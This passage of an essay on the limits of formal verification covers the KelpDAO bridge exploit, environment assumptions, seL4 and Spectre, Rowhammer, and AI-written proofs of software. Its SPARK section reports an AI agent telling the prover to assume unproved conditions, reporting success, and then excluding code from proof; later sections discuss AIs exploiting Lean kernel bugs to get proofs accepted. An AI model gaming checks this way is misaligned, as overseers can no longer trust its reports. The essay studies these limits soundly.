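The companies disagreed about who was to blame for the single verifier. LayerZero at first blamed KelpDAO for ignoring its advice and said that its protocol had "functioned exactly as intended". KelpDAO replied that LayerZero's own guides recommended the single-verifier setup to newcomers. The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026) cites an analysis which found that about 47% of some 2,665 active applications were using that setup. LayerZero later admitted that it should not have let its verifier act alone for high-value transfers. It no longer allows this, and is changing its defaults to five verifiers where possible and at least three elsewhere.

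LayerZero had solved the update dilemma for one part of its system. Nobody, including the company, can modify the contract that sends and delivers messages, so no false update can reach it. But applications need different levels of security, so the number of verifiers had to be adjustable. Changing that setting could still weaken the system, even though the code was permanent.

### True statements and sound assets

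The verifier's signature proved who had vouched for the transfer. When a statement is about a blockchain, the receiver can sometimes check it directly. Some bridges use a validity proof, a mathematical proof that the other ledger contains the transaction, so the receiver doesn't have to trust a verifier. This works because the statement refers only to data. Nobody can prove in this way that a ship has delivered its cargo or that a company's accounts are honest, and most trade depends on statements like these.

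Even a genuine asset may be worth less than it appears. OpenZeppelin reports that the KelpDAO attacker deposited 89,567 of the stolen tokens with Aave, a lending service, and borrowed $190 million against them. The tokens were real rsETH and Aave's contracts worked correctly, but the theft had removed the backing that gave the tokens their value. Aave faced an estimated $124 million to $230 million in bad debt.

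Transaction limits can help here, because they work even when the system can't tell whether the information it receives is true. KelpDAO detected the attack within the hour, so a bridge that released at most $5 million an hour would have lost roughly that much. Honest customers with large transfers would have to wait, but that is probably acceptable for a bridge holding over a billion dollars.

### Hardware

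Purchased hardware is the hardest supply to inspect. Anyone can copy a software update, rebuild it and compare the two files, but a chip's circuits are too small to see. To read them, a laboratory has to remove the chip's layers one at a time and photograph each with an electron microscope, which destroys the chip. If one chip in a shipment of 1,000 has an added backdoor, and the buyer has 20 taken apart and uses the other 980, the chance of finding the backdoor is 2%.

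Testing a chip from the outside doesn't help much either. A backdoor triggered by one particular 64-bit number is as hard to find as a single bad input among the calculator's eight-byte messages, because there are far too many values to try. Diverse double-compiling doesn't help, because Wheeler defines a program as matching its source if it does what the source specifies on a machine that works correctly.

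Buyers can still run the same calculation on chips from different makers and compare the answers. This exposes a chip that gives wrong results, but not one that calculates correctly while leaking a key. Buyers can also get ordinary chips from retail shops. An attacker who doesn't know which chip will reach the target has to alter many of them, and each altered chip gives a laboratory another chance to find the change.

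For most buyers, a deliberately altered chip is probably a smaller worry than a malicious update. The attacker has to alter the chip before the sale, often years before knowing what it will be used for, and can't easily change the design afterwards. The buyer can't either, so a backdoor in the circuits may last as long as the device.

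## What a proof assumes about the world

Proofs about real systems rest on environment assumptions, which are statements about hardware, users, physics or other systems that the proof takes as given. For example, anyone who proves a theorem about software running on a chip they can't inspect has to assume that the chip works. If an attacker can make one of these assumptions false, the system may fail even though the program has no bug and the proof has no mistake.

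### World, specification and requirement

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out a compact way to write this down in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*, a 1997 paper on how to describe what software is for:

W, S ⊢ R.

W stands for the assumptions about the world, S for the specification of the machine, and R for the requirement, which is what people want to be true in the world once the machine is running. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from W and S alone. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes E instead of W. He points out that S can mention only events the machine takes part in, such as a sensor switching on, while R is usually about things further from the machine.

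His example is a lift. Suppose R is that a rising car stops within a quarter of an inch of the floor. W is that the floor's sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and that the car rises another 8 inches after the motor switches off. S requires the controller to switch off the motor as soon as the sensor comes on. The car then stops 0.25 inches below the floor, so R follows. If a worn brake lets the car coast for 12 inches, W is false and the car stops 3.75 inches too high, although the controller still meets S. The match beside the thermostat's sensor likewise made the thermostat's W false.

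A proof checker can confirm that R follows from W and S, but not that "sensor on" refers to the right sensor. The link between the term and the sensor is a designation. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, following Zave and Jackson's paper, defines a designation as an informal description of what a formal term means.

### A wet runway in Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two people died. Reverse thrust, which directs an engine's push forwards to slow the aircraft, is dangerous in the air, so the software locks it until the aircraft is on the ground. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, explains the problem using a simplified version of the accident that he credits to Jackson.

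- R: reverse thrust is available if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- S: reverse thrust is available if and only if the wheel sensors are sending pulses.
- W1: the sensors send pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.
- W2: the wheels are turning if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.

R follows from S, W1 and W2. But a tyre can slide across a film of water without turning, so W2 can be false on a wet runway. Software that meets S will then lock the reversers when the pilot needs them.

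The real software checked the weight on the landing legs as well as wheel rotation. According to Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the reversers required at least 6,300 kilograms on each main landing leg. The spoilers, panels that reduce the wings' lift, required either the same weight or wheels turning faster than 72 knots on both legs. The pilots had heard warnings of sudden wind changes, so they came in about 20 knots fast, and they banked slightly to the right against a crosswind. The right leg touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left leg followed nine seconds and 755 metres later. Until then, neither the reversers nor the spoilers would deploy, and the crew could not override the lock.

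The delay probably mattered a good deal. At the average deceleration in the report, an aircraft that braked from first contact would have needed roughly 1,800 metres to stop, and it had 2,030. But the investigators also found that the crew had not acted on the strong tailwind shown on their instruments, and that water on the runway reduced braking, so the false assumption was one of several factors.

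Jackson thinks any general statement about the physical world may have an unlimited number of exceptions. Easterbrook gives the example of mice exercising on an aircraft's wheels during a flight, and concludes that an engineer has to judge which exceptions are worth handling. For accidents, that judgement can use frequencies, because the software's assumptions don't affect how often rain falls on a runway. An attacker looks for an exception on purpose, so its rarity in nature gives little protection.

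Formal methods can still help, because people notice gaps when they have to write an assumption down precisely. In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin translated the flight manual's description of the brakes into a formal notation, which helped expose ambiguities and omissions.

### What software proofs take as given

A recent proof about SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows, comes with an unusually clear list of its assumptions. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, used 237,000 lines of Lean to verify 16,700 lines of code in the programming language Rust. They trust:

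- that their formal specifications match the published standards;
- the tools that translate the Rust code into a Lean model;
- Lean's proof checker;
- the Rust compiler;
- that the processor's special instructions do what the vendors' manuals describe;
- that other code calls the library only in the permitted ways.

The list does not include whoever wrote the proofs, mostly AI agents. Nobody has to trust them because Lean checks every step. This partly answers an old objection by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, whom Böhme quotes. They thought program verification was bound to fail because mathematicians come to believe a proof by discussing it, and nobody discusses proofs about programs. When a machine checks the proof, people need to discuss only its assumptions and conclusion.

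One function in the paper, simplified from the code for an encryption standard called ML-KEM, illustrates an assumption about callers. It finds the remainder when x is divided by 3,329 without a slow division. It multiplies x by 1,290,168, drops the last 32 binary digits to get the quotient, and subtracts 3,329 times the quotient from x. The theorem covers every x below 6,658. The method works well beyond that limit and first fails at x = 2,173,836, where it gives a quotient of 653 instead of 652. The subtraction then produces −1, which the program's unsigned numbers can't represent.

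Engineers can have the function check the condition "x is below 6,658" on every call, which takes a little time. They can instead prove that every caller stays below the limit, or test the callers and rely on that evidence. The other assumptions behind a typical proof can also be sorted into those that are checked at run time, proved, or supported by tests, though the division is not always so clear.

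| Taken as given | Check at run time | Prove by further work | Support only by evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callers obey the conditions | compare each argument with its limit | verify the calling code | nothing, if either of these is complete |
| Compiler | rarely practical | verify the compiler, or each file it produces | that the model of machine instructions matches the chip |
| Processor and memory | error-correcting memory, or two processors that compare answers | verify the circuit design | that the manufactured chip matches the design |
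| Proof checker | not applicable | verify the checker with a different one | that the two checkers don't share an error |
| Specification | raise an alarm at clearly wrong outputs | prove expected consequences, such as that decryption reverses encryption | that it describes what people want |
| Model of the environment | compare independent sensors | derive it from simpler assumptions | that it leaves out nothing relevant |
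| Cryptographic hardness | not possible, since a break may leave no trace | show that solving the problem would also solve a better-studied one | that nobody has a fast method |

Further proof usually replaces an assumption with a smaller one. The last column lists what remains after the work in the other two columns, and most of its entries concern whether a formal description matches something that isn't formal.

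Assumptions also differ in how easily an attacker can break them. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde separates natural laws from hypotheses that usually hold, such as that nobody uses a handbrake below −50 degrees, and from expectations about how people will behave. Attackers can't change a natural law such as the speed of light, but they can arrange the unusual circumstances in which a hypothesis fails. Expectations about people are even easier to break. The KelpDAO theft, for example, began when a developer downloaded the wrong file.

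Separate proofs also have to fit together. *Verification Techniques*, a book chapter critical of formal methods, describes the attempt to verify the Viper processor. One proof assumed a single 32-bit arithmetic unit, but the analysis of that unit treated it as eight four-bit slices because the whole unit was too large to analyze. No one could firmly conclude that the slices together formed the unit that the other proof assumed.

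Even a correct compiler may not preserve security. Suppose a program overwrites a password with zeros after using it. If the compiler detects that nothing reads the zeros, it may remove the overwrite to save time. The program's results don't change, so a proof that the compiler preserves results still holds, but the password stays in memory. Böhme cites work by D'Silva and colleagues that found similar effects from several standard optimisations.

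### seL4 and Spectre

A chain of proofs verifies the seL4 operating system kernel. The first shows that the C code does what an abstract specification describes, for every sequence of calls that programs can make. For some processors, another extends this result to the compiled binary, which removes the compiler from the trusted computing base. Others show that the specification enforces integrity and confidentiality, so a correctly configured kernel stops programs from changing or reading data in ways the security policy doesn't allow.

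The chain of proofs assumes that the hardware works as documented, that a small amount of hand-written assembly and start-up code is correct, and that devices able to write directly to memory are under control. The confidentiality proof, which Toby Murray and colleagues published in 2013, covers leaks through stored data but not through timing.

Researchers disclosed Spectre in January 2018. It is a side channel, a leak through timing, power use or another effect that the specification doesn't describe. Modern processors save time by guessing which way a program will branch and running ahead on that guess.

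1. The attacker finds code that checks whether a position lies inside table A, reads the value there, and uses it to pick an entry in table B.
2. The attacker calls this code many times with valid positions, so the processor's predictor settles on the guess that the check will pass.
3. The attacker then gives a position far beyond table A, where a secret byte with the value 83 is stored. The processor runs ahead, reads 83 and loads entry 83 of table B into its cache, a small fast memory.
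4. The check fails and the processor discards the results, but entry 83 stays in the cache.
5. The attacker times a read of each of the 256 entries. Entry 83 comes back fastest, so the secret is 83.

Böhme writes that Spectre violated seL4's confidentiality guarantee. That is right if the guarantee is the requirement that programs can't learn each other's secrets, but not if it is the theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that when two runs differ only in a secret, everything in the model that an unauthorised program can observe is the same in both. The model doesn't include how long an instruction takes, so the theorem doesn't cover Spectre and is as true now as it was in 2013. But meeting the requirement also depends on the assumption that programs can observe only what the model contains, which was false on the affected processors.

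Böhme also uses the case as an example of unknown unknowns, properties that nobody knew to require. That seems only partly fair. Paul Kocher had published timing attacks on cryptographic keys in 1996, and Murray and colleagues had discussed the channels that their proof did not cover, though such a disclosure does little for a user whose keys have leaked. People were still surprised by how much speculative execution could leak and on how many processors.

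Böhme's account of the repair is more worrying, because each rule covers only one mechanism and chip designers keep inventing new mechanisms. A rule to block Spectre might forbid the processor from speculating on branches that depend on a secret. A rule to block Meltdown, a related attack, might require that cache behaviour not depend on secrets.

### Rowhammer

Jackson thought that programmers could treat the computer itself as a formal system, since its makers had built it to behave as the manual describes. Rowhammer is an exception. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in rows packed so closely that reading one row repeatedly can drain charge from a neighboring row and flip some of its bits. Yoongu Kim and colleagues, who described the effect in 2014, found it in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested.

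An attacker can exploit this with an ordinary program that has no permission to write to the neighbouring row. If that row belongs to the kernel, the program has changed the kernel's memory, which seL4's integrity theorem rules out. As with Spectre, the theorem remains valid, because it applies to a machine whose memory keeps what the processor wrote.

Error-correcting memory checks at run time the assumption that stored bits don't change. The usual kind repairs one wrong bit in a word and detects two, but three wrong bits can look like one, and the memory then changes the word to another wrong value. Engineers can also include the fault in the model, as Dullien did with a password server that stayed secure after an attacker flipped any one bit. But no proof can hold against unlimited flips, because an attacker who can flip any number of chosen bits can rewrite the whole program. A proof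 therefore has to assume some limit on how many bits can change, or where, and the evidence for that limit comes from testing the chips.

### Proving what a processor leaks

Some of the assumption about timing has recently been proved. *Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) starts from a leakage contract, which lists the events that may influence a processor's timing. The usual contract, which cryptographers call constant-time, allows the addresses a program uses, the branches it takes and the inputs to instructions whose duration varies. Programmers keep secrets out of these, and the hardware must not leak anything more.

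Without the proof, programmers have to guess what the hardware leaks. HACL*, a verified cryptographic library, assumes that integer multiplication always takes the same time. Lau and colleagues point out that it doesn't on some ARM and older Intel-type processors.

In the simplest case the property they want is, for all public data P,

(∀ s₁, s₂, n: L(n, P, s₁) = L(n, P, s₂)) ⇒ (∀ s₁, s₂, m: T(m, P, s₁) = T(m, P, s₂)).

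Here s₁ and s₂ are two possible secrets, L is the record of permitted leaks after n instructions, and T is what an observer of the processor's timing sees in the first m clock cycles. If changing the secret never changes the permitted leaks, it must not change the timing either.

Verifying a processor usually means proving that it does only what its specification allows, but that isn't enough for secrecy. Suppose the specification lets the processor handle an interrupt either immediately or one instruction later. A processor that handles it immediately when a secret bit is 1, and later when the bit is 0, meets the specification, yet anyone who watches the timing learns the bit. Lau and colleagues therefore require such choices to depend only on public information.

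They proved this for a processor design with branch prediction, interrupts, and input and output, over all programs, data and inputs. They then combined the result with a proof about an encryption program, so the final theorem no longer relies on the leakage contract being right. This is a good answer to Böhme's point about covering one mechanism at a time, because the theorem is about what an observer can see, not particular mechanisms. It therefore also rules out timing leaks in this design that nobody has thought of.

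The theorem is narrow, however. It applies to a processor that has a small instruction set and runs one thread. It covers timing only in whole clock cycles, so it excludes power use, timing within a cycle and attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. It also covers only the circuit design, so it doesn't rule out flaws introduced in manufacturing. Ordinary phones and servers use far more complicated processors, so it is still an assumption that software like seL4 running on them is free from timing leaks.

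### Cryptographic hardness

Most security proofs in cryptography show that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve some mathematical problem, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. In outline,

chance of breaking the scheme ≤ chance of solving the problem + a very small number.

The proof assumes that nobody can solve the problem in a reasonable time. Proving that assumption would also settle whether P equals NP, the central open question in theoretical computer science, so cryptographers rely on the record of failed attempts to solve the problem. If someone finds a fast method, the inequality remains true, but its right-hand side rises to about 1 and no longer limits anything. Böhme's example is RSA encryption, which depends on factoring being hard. Shor's algorithm would make factoring easy on a large enough quantum computer.

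*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 5, 2026) reports that the two companies, while testing unreleased AI models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They named no algorithms and are withholding the methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers, but both companies have moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used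 in online finance.

It is hard to tell from the announcement how serious the weaknesses are. Trying all 2¹²⁸ values of a 128-bit key would take about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion guesses a second. A shortcut that cut the work to 2⁶⁴ guesses would reduce that to seven months, while one that cut it by a factor of a thousand would make no practical difference. The announcement does show that an assumption working systems rely on can weaken without warning, even if the systems themselves don't change.

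ML-KEM is one of the American standards designed to resist quantum computers, so by the companies' account the weaknesses do not affect it. The SymCrypt proofs show that Microsoft's code computes ML-KEM correctly, but not that ML-KEM is hard to break.

### Böhme's nine challenges

Böhme lists nine reasons why nobody can make fully reliable statements about a system's security. Two concern the choice of properties, four the reasoning, and three the people involved. Some apply to testing or to the software industry in general, and not to a finished proof.

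| Challenge | An example from Böhme | Effect on a finished proof |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown unknowns | a safety proof for Bitcoin's consensus protocol did not require it to survive a split network | R is incomplete |
| Making a property precise | blocking a list of dangerous system calls leaves other ways to run hostile code | the formal property is weaker than R |
| Assumptions | RSA relies on factoring being hard | W may be false |
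| Abstractions | the SHA-3 hash function is well regarded, but its most widely used implementation had a memory error | the flaw lies below the level of the model |
| Claims about only some runs | years of fuzzing missed the bug in Suricata | none, since a proof covers every run |
| Mathematical limits | Rice's theorem | none, once somebody has found the proof |
| Endless regress of trust | Thompson's compiler | the trusted computing base may be compromised |
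| Competing priorities | turning off a feature that speeds up web pages could have stopped half of the Chrome exploits seen in use | none directly, though it explains why companies skip protections |
| Incentives | for years, hackers broke each new iPhone within weeks because there was a large market for it | none, though an absence of attacks means less if nobody was trying |

With any of the five that do affect a finished proof, the proof can be valid and the system can still fail to meet the requirement. Böhme gives real attacks for most of them but does not argue that every verified system has such a gap, so the list supports the knowledge reading of "irreducible" better than the flaw reading.

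Cormac Herley and Paul van Oorschot argue more basically, in a passage Böhme quotes, that proof is deductive and concerns a formal system, whereas a claim about a running computer is empirical. They call it a common error to speak as if real systems had mathematical guarantees, and see "no possibility whatsoever" of rigorously proving a real system invulnerable to all attacks. Murray, who led the seL4 confidentiality proof, agrees at least that the details of a guarantee matter. He and van Oorschot compare reading a formal guarantee to reading the fine print of a contract. They report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed a week to understand seL4's correctness proof well enough to give two lectures on it.

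Herley and van Oorschot are right as a matter of logic, but engineers' calculations about bridges also rest on assumptions about the world. The more important questions are how many assumptions a particular proof needs and how easily an attacker could make one of them false.

### Dropping some assumptions and testing the rest

A proof doesn't have to assume that inputs will be reasonable, which seems the most dangerous assumption to make in a hostile world. The calculator's theorem holds for every string of bytes, and Granite's holds for every program and every input, so it makes no difference who sends them or why.

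This works when the requirement concerns only what the program does with its input. A theorem about a thermostat can cover every possible temperature reading and still not guarantee a warm room, because the requirement is about the room itself. For thermostats, blockchain bridges and aircraft, W can shrink but can't disappear.

Defenders add that the remaining assumptions are explicit, so anyone can test them. Lean, for example, can list the axioms behind any theorem. There is some evidence that such testing works. Böhme describes how Bognar and colleagues studied two processor designs for protecting sensitive code, both with security proofs. They identified nine assumptions and broke the protection through each one, which gave the designs' makers nine specific things to repair.

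The reply is weaker for whatever the model leaves out. No axiom in seL4's proof stated that instructions take no measurable time, because the model had no clock. A reader checking the axioms one by one would therefore not have found the problem. Murray and colleagues mentioned timing separately because they already knew about it. Moving the model closer to the hardware, as Lau and colleagues did, reveals more of these omissions, but the new model also leaves things out, such as power use.

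Böhme proposes treating a proof as one step in a cycle. Engineers verify the system, then invite people to attack the real system. When an attack succeeds, they correct whatever allowed it, whether the code, an assumption, a missing property or the verification tool, and then verify the system again. The cycle stops when nobody can find another attack, though one may still exist. The confidence this gives depends on who looked and for how long.

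## Where flaws have been found in verified software

Researchers have been attacking verified programs, much as Böhme recommends, since at least 2011. That year Xuejun Yang and colleagues published a study in which they tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. Over three years they reported more than 325 new bugs. The bugs they found in CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves like the source code, were mainly in a front end that the proof did not cover. Csmith found no errors in CompCert's verified optimisation passes after about six years of processor time spent testing.

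In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, programs that keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code. Eleven were in unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the protocols that the proofs mainly covered.

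### lean-zip

Ten AI agents wrote the compression program lean-zip and its proofs. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a weekend of fuzzing in April 2026. The tester first deleted the theorems and documentation, in case Claude gave up early on learning that the code was verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, a total of 105,823,818 executions. It also made 48 files by hand that imitated known attacks on zlib, the usual C library for this format. Nothing produced a memory error in the verified code.

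The more serious of the two bugs was in Lean's runtime, the supporting C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on.

1. The attacker makes a 156-byte ZIP file whose header gives a compressed size of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes.
2. lean-zip asks the runtime for an array of that size.
3. The runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records. The total is too large for a 64-bit number, so it wraps around to 23.
4. The runtime reserves about 23 bytes and then reads from the file with a limit of 2⁶⁴ − 1, so the data runs past the end of the block.

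The other bug only crashes the program, which happens when the header gives a size of a few exabytes and lean-zip tries to allocate that much memory. The standard unzip program first compares the stated size with the file's size, the kind of check missing in Heartbleed. Adding this comparison to lean-zip's unverified archive reader would have blocked both attacks, though other Lean programs would still have needed a fix to the runtime.

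The clean result for the verified code is good evidence, but these fuzzers looked for crashes and memory errors, so they could have missed code that returned the wrong data without crashing. The theorem rules out wrong data only for files that lean-zip itself compressed, and an attacker can send any file. For hostile files, the lack of memory errors is probably due more to Lean's type system than to the theorem.

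### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs that the company and the verification firm Theorem produced about 123 open-source libraries. The project, OSS-Verify, starts from fuzz harnesses that developers had already written for OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. A fuzz harness is a small program that passes a fuzzer's input to a library. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure.

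1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, an open processor design. It adds checks that turn invalid memory accesses and other undefined behaviour into crashes.
2. Software generates the theorem. For every input under 64 megabytes, the program must finish normally, whatever the modelled Linux system replies and however it lays out memory.
3. Claude writes a proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, and the proof assistant Rocq checks it.
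4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library, and the process starts again with the patched program.

Claude could have made the theorem easy by deleting whatever might crash, so the project penalised patches and logged them all for audit.

Anthropic's project to formally verify existing software with AI proved 239 harnesses crash-free and found hundreds of bugs. Some of the bugs need inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to try. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) mentions a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Claude found the bugs while trying to write the proofs and patched them before finishing, so they were not flaws in verified software. They show that years of fuzzing had missed many bugs.

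The theorems apply to the patched RISC-V programs, which few people run. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes the project's statement that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM", with glibc, a different and more complicated standard C library. For example, the function that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the simple library that OSS-Verify used, and 316 in the version that glibc selected on Leip's test machine.

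Leip's team has proved a security property of a small x86 program that includes glibc. The theorem assumes one processor, and it allows the program to crash during start-up before reaching its own code. Proofs about the software people actually run therefore seem possible but are at an early stage.

### A valid proof about a faulty library

Lim and colleagues object that a fuzz harness usually makes one fixed series of calls, so a proof about it covers only one way of using the library. They illustrate this with a small invented library that can open, read and close a stream of bytes. A read should copy no more bytes than remain in the stream, but the code mistakenly compares the requested length with the size of the whole stream.

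The harness opens a stream, reads up to 64 bytes once and closes it. Nothing has been read before that read, so the remainder equals the whole stream and the mistake has no effect. The proof that the harness never crashes is valid. But the mistake could matter in another program that reads a 64-byte stream in chunks of 40, which is a normal thing to do.

| Read | Position before | Bytes remaining | Bytes copied | Bytes it should copy |
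|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 64 | 40 | 40 |
| Second | 40 | 24 | 40 | 24 |

The second read ends at position 80, which is 16 bytes past the end of the stream. As with Heartbleed, the caller may receive whatever was stored in those bytes.

Trying to prove that the position p never exceeds the stream's size s, for every possible series of reads, would have exposed the bug. The claim is true at the start, when p is 0. If it is true before a correct read, the read copies at most s − p bytes, so the new position is at most s. The faulty code can copy up to s bytes from any position, so this step of the proof fails.

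Lim and colleagues therefore propose harnesses that treat their input as a list of calls and skip any that the library's rules forbid, such as reading before opening. They built these for 29 of the 32 libraries with published OSS-Verify proofs. On average the new harnesses use 89.3% of a library's functions, compared with 22.1% for the fuzz harnesses. For cJSON, a JSON parser, the figure rose from 6.5% to 100%.

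Nobody has yet proved the new harnesses crash-free, which is harder because the calls can come in any number and order. But Lim and colleagues mention in passing that they found new bugs when they used the harnesses for fuzzing. This supports their objection more strongly than the invented library does.

Their example also shows how hard it is to cover every legitimate use. The harness for the invented library keeps only one stream open at a time, so it would miss a bug that occurs only when two are open. It also never requests more than 63 bytes, although a caller with a 64-byte buffer may request 64, as the original fuzz harness did.

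In OSS-Verify's favour, software generates the theorems from tests that people had already written, so the AI can't weaken the theorems to make them easier to prove. Anthropic was also open about the limits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the guarantee does not rule out other bugs in the libraries. The objection therefore applies mostly to people who assume that a "verified" library is safe as a whole.

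The same caution applies to a proof about the messaging app Signal. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions, with over three million lines of Lean. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proof covers a harness for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of Signal's library.

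### Two fields in the wrong order

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports on about 78,000 lines of security software. AI agents wrote nearly all of it, using SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada designed for proof. SPARK's prover proved all 49,280 verification conditions, but the software still had mistakes.

One flaw was in the code for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Both sides calculate each session key by hashing four items in a fixed order: a shared secret, a hash of the opening exchange, a letter that distinguishes the keys, and a session identifier. The agent put the letter before the hash of the exchange. The opening exchange still seemed to work, because it doesn't use these keys. But when Philipp's program connected to OpenSSH, a widely used implementation, the first encrypted packet decrypted to nonsense. This error wouldn't have appeared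 between two copies of Philipp's program, because both would have calculated the same wrong keys.

The number of proved conditions is a poor guide to how much the proofs established. Only 1,190 of the 49,280 conditions concerned the SSH code, and they showed that it had no run-time errors, such as overflows or reads past the end of an array. None covered the order in which the code hashed the fields. The mistake was probably more a compatibility failure than a security hole, since hashing the same items in a different order doesn't obviously make a key easier to guess.

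The verification of code for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers, had a similar gap. One function packed two bits of the message into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. The prover had again checked only for run-time errors. Tests against official values for the larger versions revealed the mistake.

Neither case shows a limit on what proof can do. For simpler algorithms, including the SHA-2 and SHA-3 hash functions, the project did prove that the code computes the right result. A specification that included the SSH key formula would have caught the transposed fields, provided the formula was copied correctly from the standard.

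More worryingly, an agent sometimes cheated. When it couldn't prove some conditions about another encryption scheme, it told the prover to assume them and reported success. After Philipp prohibited this, the agent excluded code from the proof in many places. Excluding code is sometimes legitimate, such as when a program uses the network, so Philipp relies on written instructions and human review to prevent abuse.

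AI agents can also get the specification wrong without breaking any rule. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example in which an AI had to translate into Lean the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The AI declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

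Tolmach and Klaus also cite a study in which 89.5% of an agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. These results are mostly about isolated statements and models, so they don't show how often finished verified software has this problem, but they do suggest that people should read an AI's specifications more carefully than its proofs.

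### Verified cryptographic libraries

The verified library HACL* has a longer record because Firefox and Linux use it. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes nine years of experience with it. About 245,000 lines of verified source generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly, and the translation tool adds 1,800 lines of unverified C. The team found errors in the specifications twice. More often, users found bugs in the unverified C, such as code that put bytes in the wrong order on kinds of computer the team hadn't tested.

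That unverified C makes up just over 1% of the output but had more reported bugs than the specifications behind the rest. The kind of code may explain some of the difference, since platform-specific routines are hard to test. Still, the verified part would need to have a great many undiscovered bugs to eliminate the difference.

Bhargavan, who works for Cryspen, the maker of the newer library libcrux, reports two bugs in the library. One was in fallback code that Bhargavan wrote for a processor instruction and that never ran on the test machines. The other was in an unverified wrapper around HACL* code. Bhargavan had heard of no bugs in the verified code.

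Symbolic Software's three bugs, described earlier, seem to contradict this, but the disagreement is partly about terminology. Two are in the specification, and Bhargavan counts specification errors separately from errors in verified code. The third is harder to reconcile with it. If the supposedly complete proof was incomplete, the bug was in unverified code, but users could not have known that from the documentation. Cryspen began revising its documentation in February 2026 to describe its guarantees more precisely, which seems like a tacit admission that the earlier wording was too simple.

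### Proofs of false statements

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a bogus Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel. In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) used the same bug to prove that 0 = 1. Since anything follows from a contradiction, Lean could have accepted any theorem, including one about the safety of a program.

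The bug was in Lean's kernel, the small core that checks every proof. When the kernel assigns a type to an expression that extracts a field from a structure, it should confirm that the structure has the type the expression names. In certain nested definitions it didn't, so a value of one type could pass for another. Forging a proof also required two expressions with the same hash, because part of the kernel relied on hashes in a way that let such a collision bypass a type check.

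This resembles the bit flip in Dullien's linked list, after which the server read a secret as a password. A proof checker also processes input, and that input is untrusted if an untrusted person or AI wrote the proof.

The usual precautions did not catch the bug. Lean listed no axioms behind the theorem, and Nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted the Collatz proof. Lean's developers had a fix available the day after someone reported the bug.

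An honest author would be very unlikely to trigger this bug by accident, since the attack needs a carefully constructed collision and custom code running inside Lean. AI agents that get credit for any proof Lean accepts are a bigger concern. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, said that "this is going to keep happening" because AIs are good at exploiting such bugs. AI agents mostly wrote the SymCrypt proofs, so the kernel must be sound for anyone to rely on those proofs without trusting their author. Anyone can recheck old proofs with the corrected kernel, which takes far less work than rewriting them.

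Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a milder case. Lean has a shortcut that runs compiled code instead of working through a function's logical definition. If a program requests one byte of text at an enormous position, the definition gives an empty string, but the compiled code returned the entire text. Together, these results imply that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and Fermat's Last Theorem follows from that contradiction in a few lines. But Lean lists the shortcut among the theorem's axioms, so a reader who checks them can see that the proof depends on compiled code.

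### The pattern

| Location | Flaws | How people found them |
|---|---|---|
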